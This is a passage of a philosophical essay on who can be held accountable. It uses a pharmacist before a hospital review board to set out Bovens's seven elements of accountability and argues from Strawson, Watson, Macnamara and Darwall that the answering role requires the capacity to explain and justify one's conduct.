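# Who can be held accountable: the answering role and the capacities it requires

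## Accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum

Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain and justify its conduct to another, which may question it, judge it and attach consequences. Ministers are accountable to parliaments in this way, and doctors to disciplinary tribunals. The English word grew out of bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. The public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), notes that the relation has almost completely reversed since then, as citizens now expect the authorities to account to them.

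Much of the literature is about how to make powerful officials and institutions answer. A more basic question is who, or what, can fill the answering role. This matters in practice when the party that has to answer is a company, an AI system, or a defendant too ill to follow the trial. To address the question, we first need a fairly exact description of the role.

### A pharmacist before a review board

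Suppose a hospital doctor prescribes a blood thinner for a patient with a clot in the leg. The pharmacist sees a laboratory result that suggests poor kidney function, concludes that the drug would build up in the patient's blood, and halves the dose without phoning the doctor. Two days later, part of the clot travels to the patient's lungs. The hospital's review board calls the pharmacist to a hearing.

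The pharmacist is causally responsible if the lower dose helped to bring about the harm, and a faulty infusion pump can be causally responsible in the same sense. She is morally responsible if she deserves blame or credit for the change, which depends on what she knew, what she ought to have checked and whether she could have acted otherwise. She can be morally responsible even if nobody raises the matter. She is answerable if someone is entitled to demand her reasons. Liability is a legal duty to bear a cost or a penalty, and it need not fall on the person who acted. The hospital may owe the patient compensation for an employee's mistake, whether or not anyone from the hospital explains what happened. Accountability is the whole relation between the pharmacist and the board, including the demand for reasons, the judgment and its possible consequences.

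Accountability differs in kind from guilt, so a person can be accountable for a harm without being to blame for it. If the laboratory had mixed up two blood samples, the pharmacist might be causally responsible for the harm yet blameless, and she would still have to explain herself to the board. Hasuo (2011), in *Accountability and Responsibility*, distinguishes accountability from responsibility by the right to demand accounts, which enlarges the external side of responsibility. Unlike her sense of duty, which is hers alone, the pharmacist's accountability exists only because someone else may call on her to explain herself.

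### The seven elements and the three stages

Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify what it did, the forum can question and judge the actor, and "the actor may face consequences". He divides the definition into seven elements and considers all of them necessary for a relationship to count as accountability.

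1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The pharmacist is the actor and the board is the forum. Individuals and organisations can take either place. A forum may be a superior or a journalist as well as a court, and an actor may be an entire agency, in which case someone has to settle which person or body answers for it.
2. The actor has an obligation to come forward. Here the hospital's rules oblige the pharmacist to attend. Bovens also admits informal obligations, such as the pressure to hold a press conference, and self-imposed ones, such as a voluntary audit. The audit strains the word a little, since an agency that can cancel it at will is hardly under an obligation.
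3. The actor must explain and justify. The pharmacist explains the change when she tells the board about the kidney result. She justifies it when she argues that halving the dose was the right response to such a result, for instance under the hospital's dosing guideline. Propaganda does not count as an account, and neither does general information for the public.
4. What the actor explains is its own conduct. The board wants to hear about the change of dose and the telephone call that she did not make. Other forums would look at other aspects of conduct: auditors at spending, courts at legality.
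5. The forum can pose questions. A board that could only receive a written statement and file it would not meet this condition.
6. The forum can pass judgment. It may find that the pharmacist acted soundly, or carelessly, or soundly on the dose and carelessly in leaving the doctor out.
7. The actor may face consequences. The board might order retraining or recommend dismissal, and it might also commend her. None of this has to happen, as long as it could.

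At the hearing, the accountability relation has three stages. In the first, the pharmacist informs the board by handing over the dispensing record and the laboratory report and describing what she did. In a routine annual review, the forum might want little more than such data, but Bovens observes that after a failure this stage often has to include explanations and justifications too.

The board then questions her. It may ask whether the information is adequate, for example whether the blood sample was taken that morning or a week earlier. It may also ask whether her conduct was legitimate, for example why, even if the result was correct, she did not ring the doctor. A good answer to the first kind of question does not settle the second. In the last stage the board passes judgment, which may have consequences. Each stage draws on different abilities in the person who answers.

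### What falls outside the definition

Much of what people call accountability fails at least one of these conditions. If the hospital published every change of dose on its website, with the patients' names removed, it would be transparent, and the records would help any board that later wanted to investigate. Bovens considers transparency necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because publication does not necessarily lead to scrutiny by a specific forum. In *Accountability* (2014), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives another reason to distinguish the two. Someone who acts on another's behalf has a duty to tell that person what has been happening, as far as possible in a form the person can understand, and may not leave them to find out for themselves. A pharmacist who answered the board by pointing to ten thousand published records would therefore not have given an account,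 despite being transparent.

Responsiveness means adjusting to what other people want or need. If the pharmacy starts telephoning before it changes doses because the ward doctors dislike finding them changed, it has been responsive, though nobody has had to justify anything. Responsiveness and accountability can even conflict. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg gives the example of judges in *Mapping accountability* (2013). A judge must decide independently of what politicians and citizens want, and if the judge has to answer for anything, it is for having resisted those wishes. Pharmacists who check hospital prescriptions need similar independence, because the check would be useless if they always gave doctors the doses they wanted.

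Consultation falls outside accountability mainly because of its timing. When the hospital asks its staff to comment on a draft dosing guideline, they contribute to a decision that has not yet been made, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. He concedes that the line is thin in practice. People who expect to answer later behave differently now, and a pharmacist who remembers last month's hearing may well pick up the telephone. Some forums also demand justification in advance. Ministers may have to defend their positions to parliamentary committees on European affairs before they leave for Brussels, and the Danish committee is very active in this way.

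Control is the broadest of the neighbouring ideas. Dispensing software that blocks any dose above a set limit controls the pharmacist's conduct very effectively, and so might a bonus for error-free months, but neither works by making her explain herself. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among others. In *'Accountability'* (2000), Richard Mulgan, a scholar of public administration, had earlier traced how the word came to cover all these ideas. Its core sense, according to Mulgan, is being called to account for one's actions. Writers then stretched it to officials' inner sense of duty, to institutions that control officials by other means, to ways of making officials responsive, and to dialogue among citizens in which nobody calls anybody to account. He finds each extension easy to understand, since each concerns something close to the core practice, but he suggests that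 they may make external scrutiny seem less important than it is.

### Mechanism and virtue

Part of the confusion arises because the word "accountability" has two uses. In *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010), Bovens separates accountability as a mechanism, the relation described so far, from accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an official or an organisation. A pharmacist who records her reasons for every change, tells patients about errors and takes criticism well has the virtue, even in a hospital with no review board. An evasive colleague who hides his records may lack the virtue completely and still be fully subject to the mechanism, if a board can summon, question and discipline him.

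Political language often treats accountability as a virtue. Bovens cites a survey by Melvin Dubnick of bills introduced in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006, in which "accountability" appeared in the titles of between 50 and 70 bills in each two-year term. In most of them the word hardly occurred again after the title. The United Nations Voting Accountability Act, for example, concerned denying American aid to countries that opposed the United States in the United Nations, and did not require anyone to give an account of their actions.

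Whether accountability is treated as a virtue or a mechanism affects what a researcher looks for. A researcher who studies the virtue measures how officials behave and finds a deficit where they are secretive, unfair or ineffective. One who studies the mechanism examines the arrangements between actors and forums, and finds a deficit where an actor has no forum or the forum cannot function. Standards for the virtue also vary by role and period. In a debate that began in the 1930s, Herman Finer held that a civil servant's first duty was subservience to the government of the day, while Carl Friedrich wanted civil servants to respond to "commonly felt needs and wants". The mechanism is easier to assess, because a researcher can check whether a forum exists and what powers it has. The question of who is able to answer arises only for the mechanism, because it contains a position that someone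 has to fill.

### A forum that is not the actor's principal

Political scientists often describe accountability in terms of principals and agents. A principal gives an agent a task to do on the principal's behalf, and later checks what the agent has done. Voters delegate to members of parliament, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and each agent in the chain answers to the principal who delegated the task. The hospital that employs the pharmacist is her principal in this sense, and its review board acts for it.

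But the pharmacist may also have to appear before her profession's disciplinary tribunal, which did not hire her and on whose behalf she does not dispense drugs. Bovens therefore insists that the forum need not be a principal, and he cites courts and professional associations as forums that usually are not. His example of a professional forum is similar to the pharmacist's case. After a medical error, a disciplinary tribunal tries to establish precisely how far the individual physician's performance met professional standards.

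Waldron draws the same contrast between two conceptions of accountability, agent-accountability and forensic accountability. In agent-accountability, a person owes an account to the principal whose business he is conducting, and the principal decides on what basis to assess it. In forensic accountability, a tribunal assesses a person's actions against an existing norm. The pharmacist's employer might end her employment because it has lost confidence in her, while the tribunal can only ask whether she broke the profession's code. Waldron adds that forensic accountability is not really accountability *to* anyone, because the person answers to the law and the tribunal only administers it.

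Waldron and Bovens disagree less than it seems. If Waldron is right about that, Bovens's forum looks like the wrong kind of thing in the forensic case, but he also says that in both cases a person has to offer a justification which somebody else will assess authoritatively, and Bovens's definition picks out that common part. The two hearings would feel much alike to the pharmacist, but they differ in where the standards come from and in what entitles the forum to call her. On the second point, Bovens, Goodin and Schillemans (2014), in *The Oxford Handbook of Public Accountability*, adopt Mulgan's distinction between forums that may demand an account because the actor works for them and forums that may do so because the actor's conduct has affected their rights or interests. The patient's family could appeal only to the second ground.

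### Do possible consequences belong in the definition?

Bovens reports a long-running disagreement about the last of his seven elements, the possibility of sanctions. Some scholars hold that accountability requires only that the actor report, offer a justification and take part in a debate, or at most that the forum also reach a judgment. Bovens sides with Mulgan and with the political scientist Kaare Strom, who make possible sanctions part of the concept. He argues that they distinguish being held to account from giving information without commitment, even if the forum never imposes them. A pharmacist who chats about the case with a curious colleague may tell the same story and face the same questions as at the hearing, but her answers to the colleague cannot lead to sanctions.

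Others have gone further and made sanctions central to accountability. Robert Behn, a scholar of public management, remarked that people who want to hold someone accountable are usually planning some kind of punishment. James Fearon, a political scientist, argued that speaking of accountability without sanctions confuses accountability with moral responsibility and departs from ordinary usage.

Waldron rejects this, saying that he agrees with Mark Philp and disagrees with Fearon. He gives the example of an estate agent who is buying a house for him. The agent cannot claim that he owes an account only when he is about to be dismissed. Because he is doing his client's business, he owes one whenever the client asks, for whatever reason. This is persuasive against the view that an account is due only under threat. It is less persuasive against Bovens, who requires only that consequences be possible.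 They are possible in Waldron's example, because a client can always dismiss an estate agent. Showing that accountability does not require possible consequences would take a case in which the client could never act on what he heard, and it is much less clear that ordinary speakers would still call that holding someone to account.

Ombudsmen are a hard case for the view that an accountability forum must be able to punish. They investigate citizens' complaints against public bodies and are often very effective in obtaining redress, but in many countries they cannot impose formal sanctions. Bovens deals with this by replacing "sanctions" with "consequences", which includes rewards as well as penalties. The term also covers informal effects, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras, and effects that a third party brings about, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement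 and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

Lindberg counts sanctions as part of the core of accountability, but only sanctions for refusing to answer. The right to punish someone for the conduct in question gives the forum extra leverage where it exists. This definition includes ombudsmen, who typically cannot penalise an agency for a bad decision but can turn to the courts if it withholds the information or justification they have requested. Lindberg argues that without even that right, decision-makers would hold themselves to account only as far as they pleased.

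The two solutions do not always classify a case the same way. If a board can suspend the pharmacist for missing the hearing but cannot discipline her for the dose, Lindberg would count this as accountability, and Bovens would too if an adverse finding could, say, damage her career. If attendance rests only on professional custom and the board publishes its findings with her name attached, the case can qualify under Bovens's definition, because he accepts informal obligations and counts publicity as a consequence. It fails Lindberg's test if nobody may penalize a pharmacist who ignores the custom.

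A third board might meet in private, only so that the staff can learn from the incident, with a guarantee that nothing the pharmacist says will have consequences for her. Someone who thinks that reporting and debate suffice would count this as accountability, but Bovens would have to exclude it.

If damage to the actor's reputation is consequence enough, as Bovens's wording allows, then almost any public hearing meets the condition, and it excludes little beyond protected reviews and casual conversation. Lindberg's version is more precise and better explains why the actor has to turn up. But it leaves out the possibility that the pharmacist may face consequences for what she did with the dose, not only for refusing to discuss it, and most people would think that matters to her. There are good reasons to keep possible consequences in the definition of accountability and to use "answerability"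 for the demand for reasons alone. The third board's pharmacist is then answerable to her colleagues but not accountable to them.

### An old definition under a new name?

Lindberg's larger complaint is that the vocabulary of actors and forums adds nothing. Political science already had a definition of accountability, in which a principal transfers decision-making power to an agent and keeps a means of checking and sanctioning how the agent uses it. In his opinion, Bovens and the "Utrecht School" around him have restated this idea in new terms that make it harder to tell accountability from other limits on power. He had already counted well over a hundred subtypes and usages in the literature and objected to adding another.

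His own definition has five conditions: an agent who is to give an account; an area of responsibility that the account concerns; a principal to whom the agent owes the account; the principal's right to require information and justification about that area; and the principal's right to sanction the agent for failing to provide them. Most of this is familiar from Bovens's seven elements. Bovens and his co-editors would expect the overlap, since they argue that a minimal consensus underlies the competing terms. They report that roughly 40 per cent of recent papers on accountability use formal definitions compatible with that consensus. They find the figure encouraging, but it leaves more than half of the papers without such a definition.

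The charge of mere renaming holds for the simplest cases, such as a minister before parliament, but it is weaker where nobody has delegated anything. Lindberg's timeline of accountability begins when a principal transfers power to an agent. Yet his own typology includes legal accountability, in which courts hold citizens and businesses to account for lawful behaviour, and courts do not transfer to citizens the power to sign contracts or drive a car. So either the transfer is not essential, or Lindberg must exclude a large class of cases that he himself counts as accountability. The terms "actor" and "forum" fit the pharmacist's relation to both her employer and her professional tribunal, even though the tribunal did not hire her. Philp (2009), in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability*, warns that scholars often distort the concept when they use it to serve theoretical models, and the insistence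 on a principal looks like an example. The charge that the Utrecht vocabulary blurs boundaries also seems overstated, since Bovens takes care to separate accountability from transparency, participation and control.

Lindberg's version makes explicit two requirements that the seven elements leave implicit. First, there must be standards for telling acceptable conduct from unacceptable conduct in the area concerned, or the forum has no basis for judgment. Second, the agent must have had some discretion. Lindberg writes that a puppet that only extends someone else's will is not a legitimate object of accountability. The pharmacist had discretion because she could have left the dose alone or telephoned the doctor. If the hospital's rules had fixed the dose and left her only to hand over the package, the board would have done better to call whoever wrote the rules.

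## Why the answering role calls for someone able to answer

A puppet is a poor candidate for the answering role because it had no discretion when it acted. Other candidates might have acted freely but still be unsuitable because of what they cannot do when the forum calls them. It is not obvious that anyone could fail in this way, because people created the role by making rules, and they can apparently assign it to anything they like.

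### Positions that exist because people accept them

The philosopher John Searle gave an influential account of such positions in *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995). Suppose a high wall that keeps people out crumbles to a line of stones, but the people on both sides still treat the line as a boundary they may not cross. The stones then keep people out, although they could not physically stop anyone. Searle's formula for this is "X counts as Y in context C". The line of stones counts as a boundary among these people, and a certain kind of printed paper counts as money in the United States. The Y term names an institutional status, which is a position that exists only because people accept it and that usually brings rights and duties.

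The formula applies to the pharmacist because, under the review board's procedure, the employee who changed the dose counts as the party who must answer for it. When the board opened the case, she acquired a duty to attend and explain herself, and probably a right to be heard, although nothing in her body or mind had changed.

Acceptance alone, however, does not seem to be enough. The hospital could adopt a rule under which an infusion pump counts as the party who must answer for overdoses. It could summon the pump to a hearing, where the chair would question it, wait for a reply and order it scrapped. Even if everyone accepted the rule, it is hard to believe that the pump would have answered for anything.

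The answering role calls for someone able to answer because most of the role consists of things its holder has to do. It resembles the position of a football referee, who has to watch the match and make decisions. If a league appointed a goalpost as referee and the players accepted this, nobody would be refereeing, even though the goalpost would hold the title. The status of being money is different, because a banknote doesn't have to do anything to have it. Other people do all the accepting and exchanging.

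### Ships, temple deities and infant kings

Courts have long given legal positions to things that cannot speak. In American maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship in its own name. A marshal arrests the ship, and anyone with an interest in it may come forward to defend it. If nobody does, the court can sell the ship and pay the claimant from the proceeds. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision caused by a pilot whom New York law had obliged it to take on board. The ship bore the liability, but any explanation the court heard came from people. British judges later found the fiction unnecessary, and in the *Indian Grace* litigation of the 1990s the House of Lords treated the owners as the real defendants in such actions.

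Indian law recognises a consecrated Hindu deity as a legal person that can own property and sue, and in 1969 the Supreme Court of India held that a deity could be assessed for income tax. In 1925 the Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for India, ruled on a Calcutta family's dispute over whether one member could move the family idol. It decided that the idol had interests separate from the family members' and that a disinterested person should represent it. But a human manager looks after a deity's affairs, and if money is missing from the temple's accounts, the court asks the manager what happened to it.

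Henry VI became king of England in 1422, before he was nine months old. He held the full office, but a council governed in his name. Anyone who wanted to know why the crown had spent money on the war in France had to ask the councillors. Once he grew up, Henry could give reasons for his own decisions, but not for those of 1423, which the councillors had made.

In all these cases, one party holds the status and another performs its tasks. Holding a status need not require any ability, but performing its tasks does. The hospital could therefore keep its rule about the pump if it also appointed a technician to speak for the pump. The technician could describe the pump's settings and explain how she had maintained it. But an account has to concern the actor's own conduct, so she would be in the answering role herself, for the maintenance, and the pump would have only the title. A company's spokesman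 is a harder case, because a company may have reasons of its own for him to report.

### The argument from role to capacity

These cases suggest an argument about what the role presupposes:

1. To put someone in the answering role is to address a demand to them, namely a demand that they explain and justify their conduct.
2. A demand for reasons makes sense only if its addressee can take it up.
3. So to put someone in the answering role is to presuppose that they can take up the demand.

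The philosopher Coleen Macnamara makes a closely related argument in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*. She argues that people who blame a wrongdoer are addressing them, and that an addressee must be able to give the response the address seeks, which she calls uptake. Anyone eligible for blame must therefore have the abilities that uptake requires.

A forum can learn a great deal without addressing a demand to anyone. If the board suspects the pump, it can send the pump to an engineer and read the report. But the board asks the pharmacist herself, and a demand addressed to someone calls for a response from that person. Macnamara gives the example of telling her children to clean their rooms. If their grandmother overhears and cleans the rooms herself, the rooms are clean, but Macnamara has not got the response she sought. Similarly, a colleague might reconstruct the pharmacist's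 reasoning so well that the board learned everything it wanted to know, but the pharmacist would still not have answered.

The claim about uptake rests on the general point that a role requires certain capacities. Macnamara observes that someone who cannot make a promise is not eligible to be a groom, and someone who cannot convey information is not eligible to be a teacher. She also borrows an example from J. L. Austin, a philosopher who studied how people do things by speaking, in which a man promises a donkey a carrot he does not intend to provide. His promise is insincere, but it would be defective even if he meant it, because a donkey is not the sort of creature to which anyone can make a promise. Austin called this kind of defect a misinvocation. Questioning a pump is also a misinvocation, but questioning a pharmacist who stubbornly stays silent is not, because she is able to answer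 and is refusing to.

The answering role requires only those abilities without which a person could not do what answering consists in. An ability is not required just because its absence would spoil a hearing. A pharmacist who has lost her voice may be unable to proceed with a hearing on Tuesday, but she can answer in writing. Macnamara warns against the parallel inference about blame, since blame can go wrong for many reasons that have nothing to do with the blamed person's agency.

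A person must also be able to answer when called to account. Macnamara accepts that the dead are not eligible for blame in her sense, but says blaming them can still seem appropriate because blame also represents a person as having done wrong while alive, and that may be true. If the pharmacist dies before the hearing, the board can still find that she was careless, but it can no longer hold her to account. The argument from role to capacity directly concerns only the abilities she needs at the hearing, not those she needed when she changed the dose.

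Its conclusion is also about what a forum presupposes, and that presupposition can be false. A board may hold an hour-long hearing before it realises that the person it is questioning has understood nothing, and so has not been answering.

### Strawson on excuses and exemptions

Ordinary reactions to wrongdoing seem to follow the same pattern. In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) examined what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude, which are our responses to the good or ill will other people show. Someone who accidentally treads on your hand while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second person.

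Strawson sorts the considerations that weaken resentment into two kinds, which philosophers now usually call excuses and exemptions. Excuses, such as "He didn't know" and "They left him no alternative", show that resentment is out of place for this injury, but leave the person open to resentment in general. Exemptions, such as "He's only a child" and the claim that a person's behaviour is purely compulsive, give us reason to see the person as someone towards whom attitudes like resentment are out of place, at least for a time. We then tend to take an objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train him. Strawson writes of such a person that "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him", and that you may talk to him and even negotiate, but you cannot reason with him.

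The distinction between excuses and exemptions also applies at the hearing. Giving an excuse is a way of answering, whereas an exemption removes someone from the answering role. If the laboratory mixed up the blood samples, the pharmacist has an excuse and can give it to the board. If she was psychotic at the time and still is, she is exempt, and the board should probably call a doctor instead of asking her to explain herself.

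Strawson also mentions several grounds for exemption, which would impair different parts of an account. Someone with a delusional picture of the world could not reliably report the facts to the board. Someone whose behaviour makes no sense even to himself could report what he did but not explain it. Someone who lacked any moral sense might explain what he did well, but it would be unclear whether he could justify it or could only repeat what the board wanted to hear. This is some evidence that the ability to answer is a collection of abilities, and that a person might have only some of them.

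This evidence is limited, partly because Strawson calls his own contrast crude and gives cases that fall between the two attitudes. A psychoanalyst, for example, suspends ordinary moral reactions to a patient so that suspending them will become less necessary. We can also take the objective attitude toward a fully capable adult, to escape the strains of involvement or to help set policy. A hospital manager who calculates the pharmacy's error rate per thousand prescriptions is looking at the pharmacist in something like this way, but this does not show that the pharmacist is unable to answer. Strawson also holds that the general framework of reactive attitudes neither needs nor permits a justification from outside, so he is better evidence for what people presuppose when they call someone to account than for whether they ought to do so.

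### Watson on blame as moral address

Excuses are easier to explain on Strawson's account than exemptions. Holton points out in *Free Will XI*, a set of lecture notes, that reactive attitudes respond to a lack of good will. They therefore lose their basis when we learn that the person was pushed or did not know what harm he would cause. But a young child or a deranged adult can show plenty of ill will, so something else has to explain why we exempt them.

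In *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987), Gary Watson described reactive attitudes as "incipient forms of communication". To blame someone is to begin to address a moral demand to him, and this makes sense only if he can understand it. Watson thinks the problem with blaming someone who cannot understand the demand is conceptual, and not merely that the blame will have no useful effect.

Three philosophers have raised difficulties for this idea. T. M. Scanlon objects that people often keep their resentment to themselves, and a private feeling does not communicate anything. Macnamara replies that something can be a message before it is sent, as a "No Trespassing" sign is while it is still in the garage. She argues that resentment likewise has the function of eliciting acknowledgement from the wrongdoer, even if the resentful person never expresses it. Whether or not her reply is convincing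 about feelings, Scanlon's objection does not affect a forum, because a summons and the questions that follow it are plainly communications.

According to Angela Smith, blame is a form of protest that sometimes seeks a response only from the wider community, as when people today condemn long-dead slaveholders. Matthew Talbert gives the example of prisoners in a Nazi concentration camp, who surely condemned their murderers. Their condemnation still had a point even though it failed to move hardened executioners. Talbert suggests that if blame can be fitting when it will never receive an answer, it can also be fitting when the wrongdoer is incapable of giving one.

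Watson replies to Talbert that being unable to respond differs in kind from being unwilling. Nazis and Mafia members occasionally return to a moral point of view, he writes, because they had moral sensibilities that they suppressed or applied only to some people. Someone who never had such sensibilities has no moral point of view to return to. Macnamara adds that blaming a person who is unable to respond is wrong because it casts him in a role for which he is not eligible, and that his lack of response is only a symptom of his ineligibility. She admits that a full defence would need a theory of what makes someone eligible for a role, which she does not supply.

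Talbert may well be right that condemnation can have a point whether or not its target can answer, as the prisoners' blame of the guards did. But calling someone to account differs from condemning him, because it lets the forum ask questions and the actor explain himself. A tribunal that only denounced people might serve the truth and comfort the victims, but no one would have the role of answering. Forums also have a practical reason to distinguish inability from refusal. A board can reasonably penalise a pharmacist who refuses to explain the dose, but it would be absurd to penalise one who cannot understand the question.

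On the views Macnamara discusses, uptake of blame means sincerely acknowledging one's fault, typically by feeling guilty and making amends, so it requires a capacity for guilt. This requirement does not apply to answering a review board, because the board demands reasons, and the pharmacist can give those without feeling guilty. What the board may expect of her once it has found her at fault is a separate question.

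### Darwall's second-person standpoint

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, compares two ways of giving a man who is standing on your foot a reason to move. You could get him to see that you are in pain, so that he wants the pain to stop. Anyone who could relieve your pain would have this reason, and he is merely well placed to act on it. You would not have to address him, because a whimper might do. Alternatively, you could demand that he get off. He can accept this as a reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to demand it, and he must then also accept that you have grounds for complaint if he stays.

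The two reasons can favour different actions. *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism* (Miller 2014) quotes a variant from Darwall's earlier book in which the man, by keeping his foot firmly on yours, could shock two other people who are treading on feet into stopping. Concern about the total amount of pain might then favour his staying put, but your demand would still require him to move.

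Darwall calls a reason of this kind second-personal, because its validity depends on relations of authority and accountability between the person making the demand and the person receiving it. He defines four notions in terms of one another: practical authority, a valid demand, a second-personal reason, and being responsible to someone. He argues that a claim involving any of them can't be established from claims that involve none. Holding someone responsible also presupposes an ability that Darwall calls second-personal competence. If you hold a man responsible for failing to move his foot, you suppose that he could recognise your demand as legitimate and hold himself to it. By contrast, you can think it prudent for him to take his medicine, and even advise him to take it, without supposing that he could see the point for himself. You might just tell him to trust you.

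Darwall illustrates the supposition with a sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups and reminds him that she can put him in detention if he refuses. She may be notifying him of an authorised penalty or trying to frighten him into obeying. Using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's terms, Darwall calls the first obligating the private and the second merely obliging him. A gunman can oblige people to hand over their wallets, but they do not owe him anything. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall credits a version of this point to the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf. Fear can move anyone who dislikes a penalty, but according to Pufendorf, a person under an obligation must also be able to recognise that the penalty would fall on him justly.

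Responding to threats does not by itself show an ability to answer. A dog can learn to stay off the sofa, and a dispensing program could adjust its output whenever an operator marked it down. Neither has to recognise that anyone was entitled to object. The pharmacist may attend the hearing only because she is afraid of losing her job. The board can accept that as long as she is able to recognise its right to ask, however reluctantly.

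### Is it enough that accountability does good?

Some philosophers would reject this whole approach. They think blame and punishment are justified by their good effects on behaviour, whether or not the target can take up a demand. They would explain why a deranged person is exempt by saying that blaming him does not normally improve his behaviour. But on this view, whether the target must be able to answer depends on the facts of each case. If putting a pump on trial made the hospital's engineers more careful, the trial would be as well justified as any other.

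Darwall replies that good effects are the wrong kind of reason, because they can give someone reason to want the authority to make a demand but not reason to believe they have it. The review board might well prevent some errors if it could question pharmacists about their marriages, but that doesn't give it the right to ask. Darwall attributes this view to Strawson, quoting him as saying that usefulness is not even the right sort of basis for these practices.

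Strawson supports this view less clearly than the quotation suggests. Miller shows that Strawson attributes the quoted words to an imaginary participant in the free will debate, one of the two parties he hopes to reconcile. In the last paragraph of the lecture, Strawson says that the defender of usefulness has the right view, provided that he modifies it radically. Miller concludes that good consequences look like the wrong kind of reason when we are involved with one another, but may look like the right kind when we temporarily take a detached standpoint. McGeer (2014) goes further and reads Strawson as an avowed consequentialist, who ultimately judges the practices by their results.

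Darwall's reply is also weaker against people who use results only to assess whole practices. *Morality, Accountability and the Wrong Kind of Reasons* (2015) argues that he confuses being right to establish a practice with having a right to establish it. Hospital trustees might be right to set up a review board because such boards reduce errors. The board would then summon the pharmacist because the rules make her answerable to it, and its members might never mention error rates. The board's usefulness would justify having it, but the reasons its members gave would still be the kind Darwall wants.

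So the objection from usefulness may be right about why we should have accountability at all, but it does not show that a pump can fill the answering role. Whatever justifies accountability, the practice consists of asking for reasons and assessing them. If a mock trial of the pump made engineers careful, that would be a good reason to hold one, and there may be good reasons to recall or redesign the pump, but in none of these cases would the pump be answering.

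Much of the usefulness of accountability also depends on people's ability to answer. A pharmacist who expects the board to ask for her reasons is more likely to make sure she has some. Strawson makes a related point about blame and punishment: "Our practices do not merely exploit our natures, they express them." He thinks we can't even understand how these practices work unless we remember that they express attitudes. The hardest cases for this argument arise when treating someone as able to answer helps to make him able, as parents hope when they ask a small child why he hit his sister. But the benefit still depends on an ability that the child is acquiring.

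### From a demand to shared authority

Darwall also concludes, with more resistance from others, that anyone who addresses a demand to another person is committed to sharing a basic authority with that person. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the argument starts from the idea that when I make a demand, I suppose that you can comply because you recognise my authority. To do that, you must be able to make the same demand of yourself. You must therefore be able to see the authority behind it as your own, from a point of view we share, and in this respect we are equals.

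The step from recognising an authority to sharing it seems too quick. A private can understand that the sergeant may give him orders, but it is not obvious that he must see himself as sharing her authority. Darwall answers that the power to give orders remains hers, and the private shares only the authority to hold himself accountable. The sergeant relies on his having that authority when she blames him for disobeying and expects him to see that he is to blame.

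Slavery is the hardest test, because masters have given slaves commands for thousands of years without treating them as equals. Darwall does not want to call these masters conceptually confused, but Korsgaard (2007), in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, thinks he should be more willing to say something like that. A master who gives orders to a person he treats as an object depends on that person's ability to understand and respond, and Korsgaard finds something especially perverse in using that ability this way. Her point shows that a command presupposes understanding in the person who receives it. It does not settle whether a command also commits the master to equality, since a master who denied that the slave was his equal would be wicked but not obviously inconsistent.

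Another critic, the Kant scholar Oliver Sensen, attacks Darwall's starting point, objecting that making a claim on someone does not by itself put that person under an obligation. Schaab, in *Kant and the Second Person*, replies that Darwall never held that it did. On Darwall's view, your demand that the man get off your foot is valid only if it could be addressed from a standpoint that you both share. This answers the charge that anyone can create a duty just by making a demand. But Darwall's idea of a shared standpoint includes a good deal of Kant's moral theory, and most boards and parliaments operate without settling whether that theory is correct.

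Darwall thinks that we discover our capacity to obligate ourselves by responding to the demands of others. Korsgaard thinks that others can obligate us only because we already have this capacity. In her view, self-conscious beings have authority over themselves because they can ask whether a consideration they are about to act on is really a reason. If she is right, the answering role depends on an ability that does not come from being questioned, which strengthens the case for a capacity requirement.

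The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also asks why a person could not opt out of the practice of making and accepting demands, like Rousseau's solitary walker, and whether "the moral community" is the kind of thing that can make a demand. People caught in the same snowstorm can say "we", but that does not make them a party that could ask anything of anyone. People playing a game together are closer to being one.

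These questions are serious for morality in general, but they matter much less to accountability in the sense at issue here. A review board has members, a chair and a procedure for putting questions, so it is clear who is asking, and the pharmacist cannot escape its authority by losing interest in it. The argument from role to capacity depends only on the earlier, more modest part of Darwall's view, that to call someone to account is to treat them as able to recognise a demand for reasons and respond to it as such. It does not depend on the claim about equality, since sergeants can treat privates this way, and employers their employees, whether or not they are equals in any other respect.

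### The seven elements and the abilities they seem to require

"Able to take up the demand" is still vague, but it becomes more definite when applied separately to each element of Bovens's definition. The argument most strongly supports requiring the abilities to explain, justify and take questions, because those are the activities the demand calls for. Its support is weakest for the first and last elements, the relationship and the consequences. A ship under arrest is already in a legal relationship with a court and can be subjected to a forced sale, though it can't do anything.

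| Element of accountability | Ability it seems to require of the actor | The pharmacist's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A relationship between actor and forum | To remain the same identifiable party from the conduct to the hearing, and to grasp that the forum is entitled to ask | She is the person who changed the dose, and she knows what the board is |
| 2. An obligation to come forward | To understand a duty and act on it, beyond reacting to threats | She attends because the hospital's rules require it |
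| 3. Explaining and justifying | To report facts, give reasons and relate them to a standard | She cites the kidney result and argues that halving the dose was the right response |
| 4. The actor's own conduct | To know or recover what one did and why, and to recognise it as one's own | She can say why she did not telephone the doctor |
| 5. Questions from the forum | To follow a question and fit the answer to it, including a question one did not expect | She can say whether the blood sample was fresh when the board asks |
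| 6. Judgment by the forum | To understand a finding as a verdict on one's conduct, and to accept or dispute it | She sees why the board accepts the dose but criticises her silence |
| 7. Possible consequences | To be affected by a consequence and connect it with the conduct | She understands retraining as a response to what she did |

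## Understanding the demand and the standards behind it

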